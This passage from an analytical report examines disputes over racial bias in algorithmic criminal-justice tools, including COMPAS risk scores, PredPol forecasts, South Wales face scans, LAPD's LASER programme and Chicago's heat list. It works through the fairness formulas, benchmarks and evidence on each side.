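Both calculations are correct, and people have good reason to want each one. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often such scores are right. A defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway, and in Broward County that chance was nearly twice as high for a Black defendant as for a white one.

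### Why both findings held

Later in 2016, four groups of academics working separately concluded that no score could pass both tests when police rearrest one group more often than the other, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The simplest demonstration is a formula that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, applied to the Broward data:

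*FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR*

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people not arrested again whom the score flagged. The base rate (p) is the share of the whole group who were arrested again. The positive predictive value (PPV), which Northpointe relied on, is the share of flagged people who were arrested again. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people arrested again whom the score flagged.

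The formula follows from the definitions of its terms. Among flagged people, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every right one. Multiplying by TPR gives the number of wrong flags per person who has the outcome. Multiplying that by p/(1−p) gives the number per person who does not have it, which is the false positive rate.

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and police will rearrest 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. In each group, 60 per cent of the people an algorithm flags as high risk will be rearrested (its positive predictive value, or PPV), and the algorithm flags 60 per cent of the people who will be rearrested (its true positive rate, or TPR).

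- In group A, 500 people will have a new arrest and the score flags 300 of them. Since 60 per cent of flags are right, the score must flag 500 people altogether, so 200 flags are wrong. Another 500 people have no new arrest, and 200 out of 500 is a false positive rate of 40 per cent.
- In group B, 200 people will have a new arrest and the score flags 120 of them. It flags 200 people altogether, so 80 flags are wrong. There are 800 people with no new arrest, and 80 out of 800 is 10 per cent.

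The score flags the same share of people who are later arrested in both groups, and a flagged person is equally likely to be arrested in either group. But among people who are not arrested, members of group A are four times as likely to be flagged as members of group B.

The base rates in Broward County were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. That difference alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the white rate. COMPAS also flagged 72 per cent of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, against 52 per cent of the white ones, which widened the gap. The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed it. Together, these differences produce the false positive rates that the journalists reported, 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants.

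Closing the gap in error rates would require giving up equal PPV. Chouldechova tried this by changing how the Broward scores were interpreted until the errors fell equally on both groups. The PPV for white defendants stayed at 59 per cent and the PPV for Black defendants rose from 63 to 69, so a high score no longer meant the same thing for both. "You would have to treat people differently," she told ProPublica. One way is to require a higher score before flagging a Black defendant, which many people would call discrimination.

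In reports of this research, "impossible" applies only to exact equality. Chouldechova found that officials have a wide choice of error rates if the PPVs are allowed to differ by even a few percentage points. The conflict also disappears if the two groups have the same base rate or the score makes no mistakes. The formula shows only that some gap must exist, so an authority cannot use it to excuse every gap, however large.

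### Errors on both sides

Among other objections in a 37-page critique, Northpointe argued that the journalists should not have combined medium scores with high ones. They replied in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity grew when they counted only high scores. Black defendants with no new arrest were then three times as likely as white ones to have a high score.

The company also accused them of ignoring the base rate. They answered that they had adjusted for reoffending, criminal history, age and sex in a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors. Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. This evidence is useful but weaker than the simple count of errors. The COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 questions, but the regression included only a handful of characteristics. It also divided defendants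 into three age bands. If COMPAS scores change sharply with age within a band, and Black defendants are younger on average, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race.

One of the journalists' replies was wrong. They calculated a likelihood ratio, the TPR divided by the FPR, which measures how much a flag should change an estimate of a person's risk. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones, and they concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Their own table shows the opposite, since 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of Black defendants with higher scores. A higher score was weaker evidence of risk for Black defendants, but their higher base rate of reoffending more than offset this.

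Nobody noticed a more serious error for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their score and found too many of them after 1 April 2014. ProPublica’s journalists had collected arrests only until the end of March 2016, so they could not follow anyone scored after that date in 2014 for a full two years. They correctly dropped such defendants who had no new arrest, but kept those who did. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

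The false positive rate did not change, because it counts only people with no new arrest. With the corrected base rate, however, Chouldechova's formula gives a PPV of about 52 per cent for all defendants, down from the 61 per cent the journalists had reported. The mistake therefore did not affect their main finding, but it made COMPAS look more reliable than it was. Barenstein could find the mistake because the journalists had published their data, whereas Northpointe's model was still secret.

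### Arrests are not crimes

Both sides had counted new arrests, because nobody knew who had reoffended. Chouldechova notes that American police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures. So some of the people with no new arrest had probably committed a crime without getting caught.

This could undermine Northpointe's defence as well as the journalists' accusation. In both groups A and B, 60 per cent of flags seemed right. But if police catch everyone who reoffends in group A and only four out of five in group B, whatever their scores, then group B has 250 reoffenders, not 200, and the score has flagged 150 of them. That makes 75 per cent of group B's flags right, compared with 60 per cent in group A, so the flag is less reliable in the group that police watch more closely. If police instead solve fewer of the crimes in group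 A, as they may in poor neighbourhoods that they neglect, the correction goes the other way, and the Broward data cannot show which is true.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used three statistical methods on the same data to compare Black defendants with others who were similar in criminal history, socioeconomic status and location. Black defendants' scores were 12 to 19 per cent higher, depending on the method, and Hispanic defendants' scores were 5 to 9 per cent higher. The researchers conclude that race causes the higher scores. But they could only compare people on the characteristics in the data, and criminal history depends partly on whom the police arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a Black defendant with two past arrests has probably offended less than a white defendant with two,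 and the true bias is larger than the estimate. Unrecorded differences between the groups could also mean that the true bias is smaller.

They also trained a standard model on the Broward data, and its predictions were about a fifth more unequal than the data, by a common measure of disparity. They explain that a model trained to predict arrests accurately will learn to use traits correlated with being Black. They did not test COMPAS because its model is a trade secret, but they argue that it probably does the same.

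Critics of fairer scores say that they are less accurate, so courts will release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that accuracy here means agreement with arrest records, so a score that agrees less with those records may still be better at predicting crime. That is possible, but by their own argument they lack a reliable record of crime, so they cannot show that the adjusted score predicts it better.

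Violence is harder to predict because it is rare. The journalists found that only 20 per cent of COMPAS's predictions of violent reoffending were right. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, argues that other tools must have the same problem, since in most places police arrest only 2 to 5 per cent of defendants for a violent felony before trial. If 30 of 1,000 defendants will be arrested for violence, a tool that flags 60 per cent of those 30 and 15 per cent of the others will flag 18 of the right people and about 146 of the wrong ones, so about 11 per cent of its flags will be right. That tool has a likelihood ratio of 4 (60 divided by 15), and current tools have ratios between about 2 and 6 in published evaluations. For half of the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be about 32.

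Pollanen also shows mathematically how heavy policing can make a score less reliable. Many tools add up points for past arrests, missed court dates and pending charges. If heavy policing gives more of these points to people who will never be violent, more of them will cross the threshold, and moving the threshold won't fix the problem. The proof assumes that violent people collect points at the same rate in heavily policed and less policed groups. If heavy policing gives violent people more points too, the gap in reliability between the groups will be smaller. The likelihood ratios from Broward County (1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants) fit the theory, but they could have other explanations.

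The county kept using COMPAS, and officials told ProPublica at the end of 2016 that they had changed nothing in response to its findings or to the academic papers. Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool* reports that in July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against a defendant who had challenged the use of COMPAS in his case.

### PredPol in Oakland

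COMPAS scores people, whereas PredPol forecast where crime would happen. The software, later renamed Geolitica, divided a city into boxes about 150 metres across and listed the ones where officers should spend time on each shift. Its designers borrowed the method from models of earthquake aftershocks:

*expected crime in a box = the box's long-run average + a boost for each past crime there, which fades with time*

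The software used only the type, place and time of recorded crimes. The company presented the absence of data on race as a protection against bias, but leaving out race does not prevent bias if the crime records are skewed.

Kristian Lum, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and the political scientist William Isaac tested this in 2016. The designers had published their algorithm, so Lum and Isaac could run it without the company's help. They gave it the Oakland police's 2010 records of drug offences and had it forecast each day of 2011. Pollanen bases his assumption about heavily policed groups on their work.

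They also needed an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They built a simulated population that matched Oakland's, then used a national health survey to estimate how likely each simulated person was to use drugs, given characteristics such as age, sex, race and income. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, both largely poor and non-white areas, and the algorithm would have sent patrols there. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, although their estimated rates of drug use were similar.

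Then they ran the simulation again, this time assuming that officers would record 20 per cent more crime in the boxes they visited. The algorithm predicted crime with increasing confidence in the places it had already chosen. This is the same feedback loop as in the two imaginary districts, but it starts from real police records.

The simulation shows what the algorithm would do with skewed records, but not that PredPol did this in a real city. Drug offences are close to the worst case for a feedback loop, whereas the first tests of PredPol used burglary and car crime. The survey estimate also assumes that people of the same age, sex, race and income use drugs at the same rate in every neighbourhood. It measures drug use, much of which happens at home, while police records include dealing in the street. Some of the difference between the two maps could therefore reflect real differences in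 drug crime rather than biased policing.

### Leaked forecasts and a field trial

In December 2021 The Markup, an American non-profit newsroom, and the technology site Gizmodo published an analysis of 5.9 million forecasts that PredPol's software had sent to 38 police forces and other agencies between 2018 and early 2021. The reporters had found the forecasts on an unsecured server, and they compared the locations with census data. In most of the places they studied, the software made more forecasts for areas with fewer white residents and more Black and Latino ones. It also targeted poorer areas more.

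PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data incomplete and erroneous. More broadly, the company argued that it used crimes reported by victims, which officers' prejudices cannot distort in the way they distort arrests. The reporters replied that, in national surveys, white victims of violent crime are less likely than Black or Latino victims to go to the police. If that holds for the crimes PredPol forecast, reports will overstate the share of crime in Black and Latino areas even when officers behave perfectly.

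But The Markup compared the forecasts with the number of residents, not the amount of crime. If people in the poorer areas did suffer more burglaries, accurate software would have sent more patrols there, and some residents would have wanted them. The reporters also looked for harm in arrest records from 11 of the forces, and found no strong link between a forecast for an area and the number of arrests there. They showed that the software put more of its forecasts in Black, Latino and poor areas, but not that these forecasts were wrong or had led to more arrests.

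The only experiment came from PredPol's side. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler, who had helped to found the company, and Matthew Valasik published an analysis of arrests during a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. On randomly chosen days, officers received maps drawn by the algorithm, and on the others they received maps drawn by the department's crime analysts. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of day in the racial and ethnic mix of the people arrested. There were more arrests in the areas the algorithm marked, but not after they adjusted for the higher crime rate there.

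A randomised trial is stronger evidence about arrests than a simulation or a map of forecasts, but this one compared the algorithm with human analysts who used the same police records. If those records were skewed, both maps would have been skewed, and the trial would have found no difference. At most, it could show that PredPol was no worse than the method it replaced. A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a difference too small for the trial to detect. The adjustment for higher crime in the boxes used police-recorded crime, which was the figure in dispute.

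Nobody in this dispute had an independent count of crime. Lum and Isaac came closest, but they had to project a national survey onto Oakland's streets. The Markup used the census, which counts residents, not crimes. PredPol and its founders used police reports and arrests. National victim surveys do find unreported crimes, but they interview far too few people to estimate burglaries in a single neighbourhood, let alone in a box 150 metres wide. The dispute was still unresolved when Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020.

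### South Wales and the choice of benchmark

The choice of benchmark was already a problem in the cases of Oak Park's traffic stops and Brazil's facial recognition arrests. The case of police in South Wales has enough figures to work through.

When Welsh police launched an app that lets officers check a person's identity by photographing their face, Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, complained that trial data already showed officers disproportionately scanning ethnic minorities. The group later obtained figures for the whole of 2025 through a freedom of information request. The Guardian reported them in November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarises its story. Officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children, including two under ten. Ethnic minority people made up 24 per cent of those scanned (about 65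 of the 271), compared with about 7 per cent of the area's residents and 11 per cent of the people arrested there.

| Benchmark | Ethnic minority share | Scans this share would predict | Actual scans as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 7% | 19 | 3.4 |
| Arrests | 11% | 30 | 2.2 |

The Guardian reported that ethnic minority people were four times as likely as white people to be scanned, which is consistent with the table. The 3.4 figure compares ethnic minority people's share of scans with their share of residents. White people made up 93 per cent of residents but 76 per cent of scans, so the ratio between the two groups is higher, at 4.2. The same calculation with arrests gives 2.6. A campaigner could cite 4.2 and a police spokesperson 2.2, and both would be using the data correctly.

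Because there were only 271 scans, chance could also have affected the result. If each scan were independent, the usual margin of error would put the underlying share between about 19 and 29 per cent. Even 19 per cent is well above both benchmarks, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the margin would be wider if officers scanned several people at one incident or the same person more than once, because those scans might not be independent.

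Neither benchmark fits well. Residents include many people whom officers would hardly ever have reason to scan, and the force covers a large and varied area. About a fifth of Cardiff's residents were from ethnic minorities in the 2021 census, so if officers used the app mostly there, the right benchmark for residents would be close to 20 per cent and most of the disparity would disappear. This remains possible because the summary does not break the scans down by place.

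Arrests may be a better comparison because they reflect whom police deal with, but they also depend on police decisions. If officers arrest ethnic minority people too readily, the 11 per cent figure includes that bias, and comparing scans with it hides part of the disparity. Many scans also had nothing to do with arrest. More than half involved a suspected crime, breach of bail or someone unlawfully at large, but the next most common reason was a fear that people would harm themselves or others, and about one in ten was for a suspected missing person.

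South Wales Police said that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality", that the number of scans was small, and that each one depended on the circumstances facing the officer. It promised to keep reviewing its approach, but not to stop scanning. The figures measure the officers' choices, not the accuracy of the software.

The ideal benchmark would be everyone whom officers met and could not identify by other means, but police are unlikely to record every such encounter. A more practical test is to compare the outcomes of scans across ethnic groups. When the app found a match, officers made an arrest in 48 per cent of cases and took no further action in about a third. If scans of ethnic minority people produced a match less often than scans of white people, that would suggest officers were scanning ethnic minority people on weaker grounds. The force could publish this comparison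 without identifying anyone. Matches would be a better measure than arrests, because the officer who chose to scan someone may also decide whether to arrest them.

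## How did Los Angeles campaigners help end two predictive policing programmes, and what replaced them?

In 2011, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) adopted two data-driven programmes, PredPol and Operation LASER. Unlike PredPol, LASER listed people as well as places. The department ended LASER in April 2019, citing inconsistent data, and PredPol in April 2020, citing a budget crisis. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group from Skid Row, a downtown district with a large homeless population, had campaigned against both programmes and credits its organising for ending them.

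### How LASER chose people and places

LASER stood for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. The police department designed the programme with a research company, Justice & Security Strategies, and they compared removing violent offenders from a neighbourhood to removing tumours by laser surgery. It began in one police area, Newton, and by 2018 had spread to 16 of the city's 21 areas, funded mostly by federal grants.

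In each area, crime analysts read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning someone on the street. If a name stood out, an analyst looked up the person's history with software from the data company Palantir and added up points. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives the original scale:

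- 5 points for gang membership
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any previous arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on the person's record
- 1 point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years

The 12 people with the most points became the area's "chronic offenders". Analysts were supposed to make a bulletin on each one, with a photograph, address, vehicles and recent police contacts, for officers to see at the start of a shift. The area's commander then assigned officers to follow up, for example by sending a letter, knocking on the door or checking that the person was following the terms of parole.

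Under this scale, a man with no violent crimes or gun arrests could score 19 for a gang label, probation for theft and nine police contacts, while a man with one violent crime and nothing else on his record scored 5. Because every area needed 12 names, police had to list as many chronic offenders in a quiet area as in a violent one. In 2017 the department began to give 5 points for each violent crime arrest and each gun incident in the past two years. This put more weight on violence, but analysts had no instructions for handling arrests that never led to a conviction.

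Critics worried most about the contact points. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who spent years inside the department as a researcher, described a loop in which officers look for people with high scores, stop them and so raise their scores (quoted in The Appeal's *LAPD retreats from 'predictive policing,' for now*). A deputy chief, Dennis Kato, told The Intercept, "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list", but officers had instructions to look for the people on it. Department staff later told the inspector general that a contact earned a point only when the officer's card mentioned a gun. That would have weakened the loop, but the department had not put the rule in writing.

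The other half of LASER targeted places. Analysts mapped gun-related crime and drew boxes, called LASER Zones, around the densest clusters. Officers were meant to spend their spare time on duty in each zone for at least nine months. There were 40 zones in December 2018. Officers also identified "anchor points", such as a liquor store or a car park, that they linked to nearby crimes.

LASER was closer to a checklist than to a trained model, and people made most of the choices. This helped the campaigners, because anyone with the checklist could work out a score by hand.

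### The records and the 2018 report

The Coalition asked for records on LASER in 2017 and 2018, and sued in February 2018 after the department had largely ignored it, according to CBS News' *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing*. The department then began slowly releasing documents, including the October 2017 checklist for choosing and pursuing chronic offenders.

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, published in May 2018, argued that LASER and PredPol formed a "racist feedback loop", in which police sent a disproportionate share of their resources to communities they had long policed heavily, and that the data made this look neutral. The Coalition combined the released documents with focus groups and a survey of 300 residents. The Intercept reported that 76 per cent of those surveyed said police never stopped them, while 2 per cent reported at least 11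 stops a week.

Two per cent of 300 is about six people, far too few to estimate how often police stop people in a city of four million. The survey also could not link the stops to LASER. The documents were much better evidence, because they came from the police and showed that police contact raised a person's score. They showed how the programme could produce bias, but not how much it produced.

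MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reports that the Coalition asked the inspector general for a review. The inspector general works for the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian panel that oversees the department. On 24 July 2018 the board held a special meeting on data-driven policing, where the Coalition, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and police commanders spoke. On 14 August the board ordered a review of LASER, PredPol and the survey company ELUCD. The Coalition's Hamid Khan told the commissioners that anything short of dismantling the programmes would be "smoke and mirrors", Courthouse News reported.

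In August, before the review began, the department told its areas to stop entering data on chronic offenders and suspended the lists, but the public did not learn of this until March 2019. The person-based half of LASER had stopped within weeks of the public meeting, when the evidence against it consisted of the Coalition's report, the released documents and residents' testimony.

### What the inspector general found

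The inspector general, Mark Smith, had access that the Coalition lacked. His staff read the chronic offender database, visited eight police areas and examined the logs that recorded where patrol cars went. They published their review on 12 March 2019.

They found that the areas ran the programme very differently. Of the eight they visited, five chose some people on informal referrals from officers, two did not use the points system at all, and three listed people arrested only for property crime. Three areas that were using LASER could not supply any bulletins. One area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person shown, although the city's lawyers had approved wording that a bulletin alone was not grounds for a stop.

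The database held 637 people, 234 of them marked as active. Detailed scores existed for 255 people, and 44 per cent of those had either one arrest for a violent crime or none. Press reports wrongly applied this figure to everyone on the list. The figure also depends on the period counted. From 2017 the points covered only the past two years, so a man with a long violent history could show no violent arrests. Even so, 44 per cent is a poor result for a programme meant to find the most violent people in each area.

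The records were too thin to show how LASER affected the people on its list. Officers had logged 2,250 updates, a third of them arrests, but the staff usually could not tell whether an arrest was related to the programme. Officers failed to find the person in about 70 per cent of parole and probation checks. The staff linked one misconduct complaint and one use of force to someone's place on the list. This suggests that LASER intruded less on most listed people than its critics feared, but people whom police stop on the street may never learn that a list was the reason, so they are unlikely to complain about it.

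It was also unclear whether LASER reduced crime. Justice & Security Strategies credited it with a fall in Newton's homicides from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general found that, in areas with LASER zones, violent crime fell between 2017 and 2018 by 5 per cent inside the zones and 4 per cent outside them. In six of 13 areas, the zones did the same as or worse than their surroundings. The measure of police presence was faulty too, because half of the hours logged in the zones came from empty parked cars. Three zones included a police building, so every car parked there counted as a patrol.

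PredPol's records were also inconsistent. Its own tracking system recorded 901 hours of officers' time in the forecast boxes in the Devonshire area during 2018, while the department's Palantir system recorded 3,877. In Harbor, PredPol's system recorded 373 hours and Palantir recorded 9. About three-quarters of visits to a box in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so many officers were probably just driving through. The inspector general declined to conclude whether PredPol reduced crime.

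### What the review found about race

The database had no field for race, so the department could not check its list for racial disparity without extra work. The inspector general's staff looked up the race of each active person and compared the list with arrests for homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

| | Active chronic offenders (233 people) | Arrests for serious violent crime, 2012–2018 |
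|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 5% |

The review describes the two groups as roughly alike and makes no finding of racial bias. It mentions bias in LASER only in its list of the department's planned changes, which included dropping the points for gang membership and police contacts. According to MyNewsLA, the Coalition had argued that gang and parole labels stood in for race.

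Arrests were a weak benchmark for LASER because its points came largely from police records, so its list would resemble the arrests whether or not they were fair. The comparison shows that LASER added little to the disparity already present in violent crime arrests. Violent crime was also an odd standard for the many people on the list who had little violence on their record. Black people make up less than a tenth of the city's population, so their share of the list was more than three times their share of residents.

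The Coalition's figures also need checking. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* reports that nearly half of the people LASER targeted were Black, compared with 31 per cent in the inspector general's review. Both figures could be right if they count different people, because the inspector general did not look up the race of the 403 inactive people. But if the Coalition meant the whole database, about six in ten of the inactive people would have to be Black for both figures to be right.

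Another claim, that a fifth of the people targeted had no past arrests, looks like a misreading. It appears in *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* by Rahman (2022), a lawyer who works with the Coalition. The page of the review that Rahman cites reports that 112 people, or 18 per cent, had a total of zero points. The inspector general explained that some areas had picked people on referral and never entered any points. Some of the 112 may have had no arrests, but their zero totals don't establish this.

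### Why LASER ended

The inspector general advised the department to fix LASER. He wanted written rules, no minimum number of names, a way to appeal, better records and independent evaluation. The department was already working on a new version with narrower selection criteria.

On 5 April 2019 the police chief, Michel Moore, sent the commissioners a memo proposing changes. The Associated Press (2019), following the Los Angeles Times, described them as a concession to the audit and to privacy groups. At a heated meeting on 9 April, Moore confirmed the end of the chronic offender bulletins. Cangress' copy of a local television report, *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations*, quotes him as citing criticism and concerns about "whether or not it truly was fair or unbiased" to continue. He also defended data-driven policing and stressed that the algorithms did not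 use race.

The next day Moore and other leaders ended the rest of LASER, including the zones. The department's spokesman, Josh Rubenstein, explained why in the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019): "We want to reassess the data. It was inconsistent." One commissioner, Shane Murphy Goldsmith, saw it as recognition that the programmes had eroded public trust. The Coalition welcomed the decision and continued its records lawsuit, which was due for trial that August.

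There is a strong case that the Coalition started the process, since its report and request for a review came before the public meeting, and the department suspended the lists shortly afterwards. Pressure probably mattered at the end as well. The department's own auditor had told it to fix the second programme, but the department scrapped it one day after protesters disrupted the commissioners' meeting.

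It is much less clear that evidence of racial bias ended LASER. The chief named fairness as a concern, but nobody in authority had found that the programme was unfair to a racial group. Officials could agree that police areas chose people inconsistently and kept records too poor to show any benefit, which the chief could admit without admitting discrimination. The campaigners' accusations of racism led to the audit, and the auditor's findings of poor administration gave the department a reason to end the programme.

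### Two accounts of PredPol's end

The department kept using PredPol for a year after the audit. In October 2019 the Coalition organised a letter from 450 academics who rejected the thinking behind the algorithm. In April 2020 Moore wrote in a memo that the department would stop using the software immediately, because of the city's financial crisis and a freeze on new contracts during the pandemic. Khan told BuzzFeed News that "this was clearly the community rising up".

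The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* quotes Moore on projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", but a year earlier the inspector general had recorded that the department got PredPol free. The company may have been about to start charging, in which case a freeze on contracts would have been a real obstacle.

The department had also begun to move to a new approach before the pandemic. CBS News, writing while PredPol was still in use, quotes an LAPD statement about a coming "Data-Driven - Community Focused model". This suggests that the budget was not the whole explanation, but it does not prove Khan's. The pandemic probably determined when PredPol ended, and the programme was easy to cut because the department had been unable to show that it worked after nine years, while opponents had made it hard to defend. The best-known evidence about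 its racial pattern appeared 20 months after the department stopped using it, too late to affect the decision. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), the analysis of leaked forecasts whose data the company disputed, found that the Los Angeles forecasts fell disproportionately on poor and Latino neighbourhoods.

### The replacement

The department launched Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the same month that PredPol ended. *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021), a guidebook by serving officers, lists the programme's goals as more trust between police and public, less crime and more help for victims. Commanders are to be held accountable for public sentiment in their areas as well as for crime figures.

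Analysts in each area still use crime data to choose which places get attention. They look for neighbourhoods that had crime and "low community engagement" over the past year and label them Neighborhood Engagement Areas. They also still make heat maps of past crimes, use Palantir, and log officers' locations to check that they spend enough time in the chosen places. The guidebook limits the analysis of crime reports to the type of incident, place, date and time, and day of the week, but a fifth item allows "any other necessary elements", such as information about suspects.

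The points, the 12 names per area and the PredPol boxes are gone. But the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition objected in its *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (July 2020) that the department had renamed its old methods. "Hot spots" had become "micro geographic locations", and a section of its guidebook on "Offender-Based Programs" still singled out people on parole or probation, or with a previous conviction. According to the letter, the federal research cited in support of this gave reoffending rates but did not show that targeting such people reduces crime. The Coalition also pointed to a recent scandal over officers who had falsified the cards used to assign LASER's contact points.

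The criticism that the police just renamed the old programmes is fair for the one that targeted places, but weaker for the one that targeted people. Heat maps of recorded crime can still create a feedback loop, though calls from the public, over a million in 2018, should weaken it. Comparing officers' logged positions with the places where people call for help would test this. The New York researchers had to estimate police deployment from dashcam images, but Los Angeles already has the data.

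The Coalition's victories were fragile in that the chief ended both programmes by his own decision, so he was free to adopt a successor at once. By contrast, the city council in Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in June 2020. According to the Coalition's letter, the council cited its harm to Black and brown residents.

### *Automating Banishment* and after

The Coalition kept collecting records after the programmes had ended. More than two dozen people spent 15 months on a report it published in November 2021, according to the Western Regional Advocacy Project's *Los Angeles, CA. Automating Banishment* (2021). They used hundreds of police documents, including patrol maps, emails and the "mission sheets" that told officers where to go. The report's introduction, reprinted as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Automating Banishment* (2022), argues that data-driven policing serves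 landlords and developers by pushing poor residents out of places marked for investment and confining them elsewhere.

Some evidence from this later work bears on race more directly than anything the commissioners saw in the audit. The Coalition counted six men and boys, all Black or Latino, whom police killed in or around LASER Zones during six months of 2016. The inspector general's check on the use of force would have missed any who were not on the chronic offender list, because he searched by person, not by place. But LASER Zones were chosen for having the most gun crime, so police shootings would be more likely there even without the programme. To blame LASER for the deaths, one would need to know why the officers were there.

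The other piece of evidence is a 2016 paper from Justice & Security Strategies, the company that helped to design LASER. Rahman quotes it as recommending that police target "areas where there is a higher percentage of African-American residents". Rahman dates the paper to the design of LASER, but the programme had been running for almost five years by then. It is still the most damaging document in the case, because the company was using the race of residents to suggest where police should go while the department maintained that its programmes took no account of race. The Coalition published the paper after LASER had closed.

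The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) appears to have kept the replacement framework. *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing (DICFP)*, an undated guide by Architecture of Surveillance, which is critical of the department, reports that the LAPD "still uses it today". In March 2026 the department was still inviting residents to fill in surveys, in keeping with the framework's emphasis on public sentiment. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, was winding down in 2024, according to a slide from the National Academies. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition has moved on to campaigning against licence plate readers. Its *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities* lists a letter to the police commissioners opposing them and a post on the department's partnerships with Flock.

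## Did outside evidence end Chicago's "heat list" and its gunshot sensors?

Chicago's police also kept a list of people to watch, called the Strategic Subject List or "heat list". Analysts in Los Angeles had added up LASER's points by hand, but Chicago's list came from a statistical model that researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built for the department with federal grants. The department used six versions of the model between 2012 and 2019. Outsiders obtained far more data about the list than about LASER, but it ended mainly because the money ran out and the police had found no good use for it. The city's gunshot sensors, supplied by the company ShotSpotter, lasted until 2024, when a mayor who had campaigned against them let the contract end.

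### How the score worked

The first version was designed to predict who would be murdered. It drew on work by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who had found that people with social ties to homicide victims are at greater risk of violence themselves. The model used arrest records to identify these ties. A person had a direct link if police had arrested them together with someone who later became a homicide victim, and an indirect link if there was one person in between. Recent arrests counted for more, and each extra link raised the score by more than the one before.

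On 26 March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list. They were meant to be the 20 highest scorers in each police district, plus everyone with the maximum score, but headquarters staff changed some of the names based on their own intelligence. District commanders then decided what to do about the people listed. That summer a commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, who had several arrests for minor offences and one misdemeanour conviction, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel worried that neighbours who saw the visit would think he was an informer.

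By 2016 the department was using a fifth version, which ignored links between people who had been arrested together. It scored people up to 500 on their chance of being involved in a shooting in the next 18 months, as either the shooter or the victim. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists eight inputs:

- how often the person had been shot
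- how often they had been the victim of an aggravated assault or battery
- their age at their latest arrest
- their arrests for violence
- their arrests for weapons
- their arrests for drugs
- whether they were affiliated with a gang
- whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling

Police gave a score to everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, which was 399,412 people by July 2018. The programme was supposed to protect likely victims, but people who had been shot and never arrested got no score because the police had no identification number for them. The score also did not show whether a person was more likely to shoot or be shot, though an officer would presumably want to treat the two differently.

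### What the released data showed

The list was largely secret until the city's other big newspaper sued, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions 'Strategic Subject List'* (2020). In May 2017 the department published the scores of 398,684 people, without names, along with most of the facts behind each score. It withheld the formula, calling it proprietary, so the newspaper and three independent journalists sued for it too.

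The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) did not wait for the formula and used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the published scores. Each assault or battery a person had suffered added about 34 points, each arrest for violence added about 15, and gang affiliation added about 4. Every ten years of age took off about 40 points, so a 20-year-old with no record of being assaulted or arrested for violence would score about the same as a 40-year-old who had been assaulted twice and arrested once for violence. The weights are approximate, but they predicted the real scores very accurately.

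Brianna Posadas, of the research group Upturn, independently reached similar results in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* (2017), estimating that age accounted for about 89 per cent of the variation in scores. Being attacked adds many points but applies to few people, while age affects everyone, so for most people on the list the score reflected little more than how young they were.

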